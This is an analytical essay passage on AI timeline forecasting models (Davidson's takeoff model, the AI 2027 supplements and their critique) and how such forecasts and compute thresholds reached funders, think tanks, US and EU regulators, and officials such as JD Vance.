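Davidson described takeoff in terms of distance and speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute between his milestones of 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. He estimated it at a factor of 10,000 but admitted that the evidence was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, which implies a factor of roughly 100,000. He also took data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain adds about 5 IQ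 points, extrapolated "heroically" to a brain ten times as big, and got a factor of about 100.

The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

All three terms rise as AI takes over more of the work. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and research output at least doubles. With plenty of cheap AI labour, output could rise up to eightfold, based on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow research. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The multiplier is between 1.25 and about 2 when 20% of tasks are automated, and between 4 and 64 when 75% are. Most of the acceleration therefore comes after AI has already automated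 a large share of tasks.

The feedback is easiest to see once AI does all the research. Let R be the total research done so far and S the efficiency of AI software. Davidson fitted past data to a rule in which each doubling of R produces r doublings of S. Better software also lets the same chips do more AI research. With the number of chips held fixed, a stripped-down version of the loop is:

S = Rʳ and dR/dt = k × S, so dR/dt = k × Rʳ

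The growth rate of R is k × Rʳ⁻¹, where k is a constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the research workforce, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, growth stays at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows even though every researcher is an AI.

Davidson estimated r for software at about 1.25. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before, whereas at 0.8 it would take about 19% more. He called one of the inputs to the estimate "shaky", and the data can hardly settle whether r is above or below 1. His full simulation also includes better chips, limits on running experiments, and a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. He concluded that runaway software progress after human-level AI was more likely than not.

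His takeoff estimate went through several stages:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Simulation with more detail on human investment | 12 years |
| The same, with AI doing a growing share of the work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The feedback loop thus more than halves the estimate. The final drop, from five years to three, has two other causes: in many of the runs AI is cheap to train, which limits how long takeoff can last, and in some of them AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

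Of the inputs Davidson tested, the training requirement mattered most. He had taken its distribution from Cotra, and when he replaced that distribution with one whose median was 10³¹ FLOP instead of about 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034, and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The size of the gap came second, followed by the penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research.

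He also kept Cotra's cautious 2.5-year doubling time for algorithms in his central case, although he noted that most measurements in specific fields gave one to two years. He wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. Unlike an IPCC author, he was not obliged to answer reviewers' objections.

His acknowledgements thank 27 people for feedback, many of whom later used the model. They include Cotra, her critic Yudkowsky, and the growth economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec. He also thanks Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the scenario essay "Situational Awareness", and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo drafted most of the explanation of the framework in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

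Epoch AI programmed the simulation and built a website where anyone can adjust the inputs and see how the projected dates change. This gives the public more access than ministers get to climate models. Outsiders can use the site to test the numbers, but it is less useful to someone who doubts the model's structure.

Davidson presented his draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in March 2023, three months before the date on the published report, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. GovAI is a research organisation, so the talk shows that policy researchers saw the model early, but not that officials did. Trent Kannegieter later studied the report independently and, with Davidson's encouragement, posted five arguments for longer timelines. As with Cotra's report, though, the later correction that changed the model most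 shortened its timelines.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The *AI 2027* team published research supplements alongside its story. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the timelines supplement, which estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The forecasters used two methods. The simpler one extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, as timed on skilled humans, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. The forecasters set the starting horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and put its doubling time at 4.5 months. Each then chose the horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose 10 years.

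They gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the two curves give these waiting times before any allowance for AI assistance:

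| Curve | To a horizon of 1.5 months | To a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve affects the forecast date more than the choice of threshold does. The forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

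They then added a multiplier for research done with AI's help. It starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder. Because AI assistance in the model improves algorithms but does not add chips, they averaged the multiplier with 1:

overall speed = (algorithmic multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

A multiplier of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast, so a month's worth takes ten days. With this adjustment, even the exponential case grows faster than exponentially.

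Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and extends the time-horizon trend from there to a lower threshold. Then it adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as handling large, complicated codebases. The forecasters estimated the time for each gap directly.

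The team developed the story and this model in parallel for months, though readers have often assumed that the story's dates came out of the model. The team first chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median at the time, based partly on a crude forerunner of the second method. When later work moved his median to 2028, the team kept the original date because a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without changing the story's implications. The team used the model mainly to check that 2027 was plausible.

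The timelines supplement also received far less scrutiny than the story. The team says almost none of the scenario's reviewers who also received the supplement looked at it. The team did ask a few people to review the forecast specifically, most notably forecasters from the company FutureSearch, but it mainly wanted them to estimate the inputs, not to question the structure. It then added FutureSearch as an author.

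### The 2025 critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was the first thorough public examination of the models, and went through the equations and the code. It appeared on 19 June 2025, eleven weeks after AI 2027 was published. titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist who claimed no special expertise in AI. Lifland checked the draft for factual errors.

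titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Because the doubling times add up to at most 45 months, the predicted time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. A forecast that barely depends on how good AI is today has a serious problem unless there is strong independent evidence for the shape of the curve, and titotal found very little.

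Next, titotal ran the equation for AI-assisted research backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same supplement, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

The benchmark method had a different fault. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation never used that result. It used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the fitted curve had "informed" his estimate.

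Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared a graph online that compared new AI systems with a curve Alexander called the prediction of *AI 2027*. The model had not produced that curve. Lifland confirmed that the team had drawn it to give a rough sense of the forecast, so a new system that landed on it was not evidence for the model.

All this rested on 11 data points, to which titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each. Both curves matched the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

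Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo the same day. He accepted several mistakes, paid titotal $500, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He wrote that the model was unfortunately the best available and challenged others to do better. Neutral readers rated the critique highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised it for engaging in detail and giving the forecasters a chance to respond.

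The team's longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published later in 2025, attributes the 2022 anomaly largely to a bug in the code. Fixing that bug alone moved the median by nine months. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted most of the corrections. With all of them made, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Johnson also received $500, which brought the prizes to $1,000. That money and a good deal of unpaid work helped move a widely read forecast by more than two years, which suggests that a review before publication would have been cheap.

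The team became more confident about the disputed curve, however. It argued in the *Response* that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential trend can reach with a finite amount of computation. It added that a system able to manage a thousand-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one. The forecasters had mentioned the first argument in the original supplement but doubted that it applied, because METR, which measures time horizons, grades AI on its success rate and not on whether it beats people. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. A prediction of 2027 requires that change to start early, and the argument doesn't establish whether it starts at tasks of an hour, a month or a century.

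The two sides also disagreed about what to do with a weak model. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on one, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team answered that everyone who chooses a career or a policy relies on some timeline, if only implicitly, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a view similar to the team's, accepting titotal's technical criticisms but not his conclusions about decisions. In practice the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since the team also favours robust plans and asks mainly that they cover early dates. An official could reasonably follow both by preparing for 2027 without using the simulation to judge how likely it was.

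Vice President JD Vance indicated in an interview in May 2025, before the critique appeared, that he had read the scenario. He could have read the story without studying its timelines supplement, and probably few people in government had opened the code.

The AI Futures Project released a successor, the AI Futures Model, on 30 December 2025. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so faster research changes the trend itself rather than just multiplying it. It also separates the automation of coding from the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The shape of the time-horizon curve is still unsettled. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview released in August, covered when time horizons become infinite.

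### Where the methods stand in 2026

The RAND survey by Sarma and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside assessment of these models. It credits compute-based models with making their assumptions explicit, but warns that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude and that nobody has shown that brain-sized computation leads to human-level AI. The output of Davidson's model depends mostly on uncertain guesses about how quickly AI can take over research tasks. Trend extrapolation stays closer to the data, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and companies may train their systems to do well on the tests whose results forecasters extrapolate.

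Sarma and colleagues advise against simply averaging the forecasts. They sort experts into three camps. Scaling maximalists expect more computation and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by about 2030, and *AI 2027* is the most detailed example of this view. Paradigm-shift advocates think important ideas are still missing. Economic sceptics may accept early dates for the technology but expect businesses to adopt it slowly. A government can then test a plan against all three views without deciding who is right. This is sensible advice for a planner, but it doesn't weigh the lines of evidence against each other, which the IPCC did for climate sensitivity.

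The main positive finding of Sarma and colleagues' survey is that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates. They treat these as independent methods whose agreement strengthens the evidence. The methods are only partly independent, because survey respondents and market forecasters can read Cotra, Davidson and *AI 2027*.

Language models wrote most of the survey's text under the direction of researchers, who revised it, and each co-author checked every reference. RAND also put the survey through its usual quality review, but an important error remained. At one point the survey defines Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's definition. A later passage is closer to what Davidson measured. A planner who applied Davidson's three-year median to the wrong definition would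 expect to have three years to adjust after human-level AI arrives, whereas Davidson expected less than one year.

Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on the survey, along with Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines. Asking forecasters to check a description of their own work is good practice, and the IPCC also recruits authors who have published on the subjects they assess. But the IPCC adds open review, published replies and review editors. The survey is a single report by four people, who say it is not a systematic review.

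The adversarial scrutiny they call for would include testing how much each input matters and comparing predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. Specialists had identified this need long before. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), 15 experts proposed questions and methods for the field, and 12 of them then rated these for importance and feasibility. Ways of validating forecasts ranked among the highest priorities, in the same summer that Cotra finished her draft.

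## How compute-based reports reached advisers and regulators

Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that wanted to know how urgent AI was compared with other causes. It also funded think tanks, fellowships and data collection, and people from the organisations it supported went on to advise governments. The funding and the advisory work are clear, but there is much less evidence that the forecasts reached governments this way.

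### From forecasts to grants

In its plans for 2019, Open Philanthropy prioritized a "worldview investigations" function, which would document the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes and invite criticism of them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists what the team had released by then, including Cotra's draft, Joseph Carlsmith's report on how much computation it takes to match the human brain, and an earlier AGI forecast by Davidson.

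The funder had chosen to work on AI safety before any of these reports existed. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, date its first work in the area to 2015. In 2016 the funder put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra's later result fits that estimate, so it gave the funder a more detailed reason for work it was already doing. It may still have affected the size or timing of later grants. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reports that Cotra led the funder's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024.

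Ajeya Cotra did not write her draft report for officials. She released it in a 2020 forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to share its main charts on social media because the numbers were still changing, might contain errors, and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. One reader replied that her framework was to AI forecasting what climate models are to forecasting climate change.

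Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's grants on AI governance, opened *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) with a precedent from 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, whose members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress then passed a law that helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser called stories like this an inspiration but was unsure what to ask of governments on AI. He wrote that tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

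The funder therefore spent much of its money on research, careers and advice. Recipients included GovAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff. Muehlhauser chose grants based on whether the work might improve the outcome of transformative AI, but he did not require recipients to share that concern.

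### Think tanks, fellowships and data

CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. There he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. One of Buchanan's main projects was restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

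Matheny then became head of RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers need. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. After July 2024 Open Philanthropy gave a further $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million more in May 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and their fortune pays for most of these grants.

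A year after the Horizon Institute for Public Service was founded, the Chronicle of Philanthropy described it as training fellows with technical expertise and helping them get one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy was the institute's initial funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, along with large sums from other funders.

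The programme is still running. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises salaries from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones. It lists the Department of Commerce and the Senate Commerce Committee among past placements.

Many of these advisers get their numbers from Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation developers used to train each notable model, since companies seldom publish the figure. Open Philanthropy has given Epoch general grants of $1.96 million and $6.9 million, and another $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, relied on Epoch for the growth of training compute, as did much of the policy research on thresholds. Epoch's estimates describe what companies have already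 done, so an official who distrusted every timeline model could still use them.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND and a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) made six recommendations. Alstott proposed requiring anyone who makes a powerful AI model to protect it from theft, and suggested applying the rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He justified this threshold in half a sentence, saying it was several times larger than the amount used for any previous AI system. The other two witnesses were the executive director of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center (Senate Homeland Security Committee 2023).

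President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, less than six weeks later. Section 4 required companies to notify the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour.

Most of what the public knows about RAND's role comes from *Politico*. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on *Politico*'s reporting in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while *Politico* reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz added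 that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations.

That last claim goes too far. Alstott wanted mandatory security measures and an independent assessment of each frontier model, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones. The order only required companies to report what they did. Alstott also suggested requiring owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips to report them, whereas the order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips, at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, reach about 3 × 10¹⁸. Even with the faster H100, the order's threshold was about ten times higher than his. The White House evidently changed what it took from RAND, or RAND's drafts differed from the testimony.

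The matching 10²⁶ threshold is still good evidence that RAND's advice entered the order, but it is weaker evidence that RAND originated the idea, because Markus Anderljung and colleagues also proposed compute thresholds in 2023. The White House did not publish a record of who suggested which wording or why it accepted it, whereas the IPCC publishes such a record for review comments.

### How regulators justified the numbers

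| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Has applied to developers since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, is the fullest defence of these thresholds. It describes the American threshold as higher than the training compute of any existing model. The threshold was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and reaching it with 10,000 A100 chips would take about a year even if every chip ran constantly at full speed. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported crossing it.

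European legislators instead set their threshold to cover the most advanced models. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds such models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below it as risky on other grounds. Heim and Koessler name GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models that had probably exceeded the threshold by mid-2024.

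The tenfold difference between the two thresholds is a less serious disagreement about risk than it sounds, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and would increase tenfold in about 20 months. The difference mattered more for the number of models covered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written during a GovAI fellowship, uses Epoch's data to count about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Its median projections for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. If these are roughly right, both thresholds will soon cover many models that are well behind the frontier.

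President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but California's legislators used the same compute threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. They also kept the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations". Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definition of these models. Berger and Oehlsen name SB 53 among the proposals they find valuable, though they say they funded only some of the policy work they list.

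### What thresholds owe to forecasts

Scaling laws give regulators a reason to count computation in the first place. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more compute to train it, roughly as

avoidable error = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute and a and b come from experiments. Suppose b is 0.05, close to an early estimate for language models. Ten times the compute then cuts the avoidable error by about 11%, whether the developer starts from 10²² operations or 10²⁵. Because the curve is smooth, nothing in it marks 10²⁶, or any other figure, as the point where danger begins. Scaling laws can justify measuring compute, and the choice of number has to come from somewhere else.

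The thresholds in the order and the AI Act came from a list of existing models. An official could have derived either threshold from Epoch's data in an afternoon without an opinion on when transformative AI will arrive. Alstott named "progressively more general intelligence" among the threats he worried about and said that the drivers of AI progress were growing exponentially, but gave no date. Heim and Koessler cite Davidson, but for a different paper, on how much developers can improve a model after its main training run.

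Cotra's anchors are also an unlikely source because they would have given a much higher threshold. Even the lowest of her main medians is about 100,000 times the American threshold. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4's total, no developer would reach that level until about 2032. A regulator who believed her report might still have wanted to start monitoring much earlier, so this doesn't rule out that she influenced someone involved.

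A ban would depend on forecasts much more than a reporting rule does. To prevent AGI, a government must set the limit below the amount of compute that would produce it, which Cotra tried to estimate. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an advocacy essay since revised, proposes an absolute limit of 10²⁷ operations, with registration above 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four specify thresholds. Their outright limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. An error of that size matters much less for a reporting rule, where it would mainly cause unnecessary paperwork or a late warning.

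Forecasting becomes relevant once a rule is in force. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold arbitrary and argues that more efficient training makes such thresholds futile.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter to select models for testing, because a company can calculate compute before training begins and outsiders can check it. They admit that as algorithms improve, a regulator can lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but then many universities and small companies have to comply as well. An independent assessment of algorithmic progress would be more useful for that decision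 than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

On the four-grade scale, the 10²⁶ threshold reached adoption twice, first in the executive order and then in state law. Epoch's data reached citation. The record shows that advisers were exposed to Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, including through Davidson's 2023 talk at GovAI, but it doesn't show that any regulator adopted them. The forecasts probably had their clearest influence on the funder, whose grant decisions they may have affected.

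### The argument about the funder

Critics of this route care more about who was involved than about any single number. In his letter to RAND, Cruz pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given it $16 million in 2023, that Matheny sat on the boards of Horizon and of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and that large AI companies stood to gain from the order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reports that he also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, which is based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent. Cruz was a partisan opponent of the order, and his letter to RAND also accuses the administration of planning to censor speech.

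Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes a less partisan version of this criticism. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he objects to Horizon's fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. Moskovitz did have a financial interest, because he had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

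Horizon replies that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Outside funding was common well beyond this network. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large AI investments, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Winters regarded this practice as a problem too.

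Officials also heard from people outside the network. A week before Alstott testified, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what threshold should bring a model under regulation. According to a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2023), Smith said that many in the industry were still working on the question, and warned against licences that only a few large companies could obtain. RAND had advised the government for 75 years and managed four federally funded research centres, so it had little need for Open Philanthropy to introduce it to the White House. The $10.5 million gift of October 2023 also came after Alstott had proposed his number in public.

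Cruz complained that Open Philanthropy's network exaggerated the danger of AI. Some people who are more worried about AI than the funder was make the opposite complaint. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post, argues that the funder had bad timelines, with Cotra's report as the leading example, and based its funding on them at the expense of sounder views. If so, the forecasts mattered a great deal, but they made the funder's policy work less urgent.

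Berger and Oehlsen say that the funder supports people who disagree with it. They mention two studies by groups it had funded. One found that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. The funder also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI. These examples count against the idea that grantees simply repeat what the funder believes, but a funder can still influence policy by choosing which questions specialists are well paid to study. Open Philanthropy funded people who study catastrophic risks from the largest models, and such people were available when the White House needed help drafting rules. That influence on the agenda is more plausible than the claim that one of its forecasts determined the threshold.

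## How scenario essays reached legislators and senior officials

Scenario essays reached officials more directly than Cotra's and Davidson's reports did. The essays addressed general readers and gave dates, and their writers discussed them for hours on podcasts, so a politician could read the argument without an intermediary. Their influence is hard to establish, though, because official records rarely show what politicians have read, and many others in Washington were already talking about a race with China to build superhuman AI when the two best-known essays appeared.

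### "Situational Awareness" and the AGI "Manhattan Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and based his policy proposals on that date. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts his warnings that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake, as well as his call for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Transformer covers AI policy and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Aschenbrenner also made his case in a four-and-a-half-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shortly after publishing the essay, he launched a hedge fund named after it. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he profits if others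 build what he recommended.

In September 2024 Ivanka Trump, who held no office but whose father was then running for president, shared the essay on X. A commenter on a forum post by Larks later guessed that this mattered more than anything a congressional commission did, reasoning that Donald Trump seems to see the world in terms of personal loyalty. That is possible, but her post shows only that she had come across the essay and liked it.

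The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its November 2024 annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

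The timing and content are both consistent with a connection to the essay, since Aschenbrenner also expected a government project built around the leading companies. The commissioners' account of their sources neither confirms nor rules out a connection. They drew on a hearing in February 2024, four months before the essay appeared, on consultations with experts, and on public material. The essay could have reached them through the consultations or the public material. The chapter's key findings on AI cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, but not AGI, so its boldest recommendation seems to have come from somewhere other than its main research.

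In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken described putting the idea to his colleagues himself. He told them that China's progress could surprise them at any time and that they should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He thought everyone was heading towards AGI, and he cited the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as precedents for contracting with industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who was then advising the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Neither man's argument needs a date for AGI, and Kuiken's rests on uncertainty about how far China has got rather than on a forecast.

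A later report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), on protecting a national AI project from Chinese spying and sabotage, links the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay in its notes. It evidently treats the three as one story, but that is not evidence of what the commissioners had read six months earlier. A copy on the website of Prince William County, Virginia, suggests that this literature also reached local government.

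The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the essay. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people around the Biden White House took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage. In May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner published, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt started, released its own plan for technological victory. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a forum post that compares the two, concludes that the essay was probably still influential but that mainstream discussion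 was already moving in the same direction.

It seems reasonable to guess that the essay influenced the commission, but the record doesn't show that it did, or even that any commissioner had come across it. One of the commissioners may well have read it. Kuiken could also have reached the same proposal from conversations that had gone on in Washington for two years.

Little came of the proposal. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of the technical and infrastructure ones had come true or were on track, while most of its political prescriptions had not been adopted or policy had moved the opposite way. The AI companies had not merged their efforts, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for such a project. The government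 had also loosened export controls. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade, so this verdict could still change.

### "AI 2027" and the vice president

The evidence linking *AI 2027* to a senior official is much stronger, because the official described the link himself. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario in early April 2025. In mid-May, Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo how fast the AI revolution was happening in a *New York Times* podcast, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat's next guest was Vice President JD Vance.

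In the next episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat brought up his previous guest's prophecies of doom. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the interview. So he had come across the scenario some other way, within about seven weeks of its publication.

What Vance took from the scenario is less clear. He disagreed almost completely with its predictions about jobs. He expected AI to make workers more productive, as cash machines had done for bank tellers, and he thought truck drivers would get more sleep and better wages. When Douthat remarked that this was slow change compared with the predictions, Vance agreed. He had expressed the same view about workers at the Paris AI summit in February, before the scenario existed.

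Vance feared instead that teenagers would prefer chatbots to people and stop dating, a subject he had discussed with Pope Leo XIV that day. He could also imagine AI-driven interference with communications in space and a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account was safe.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans subject to Chinese AI. He added that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Church would.

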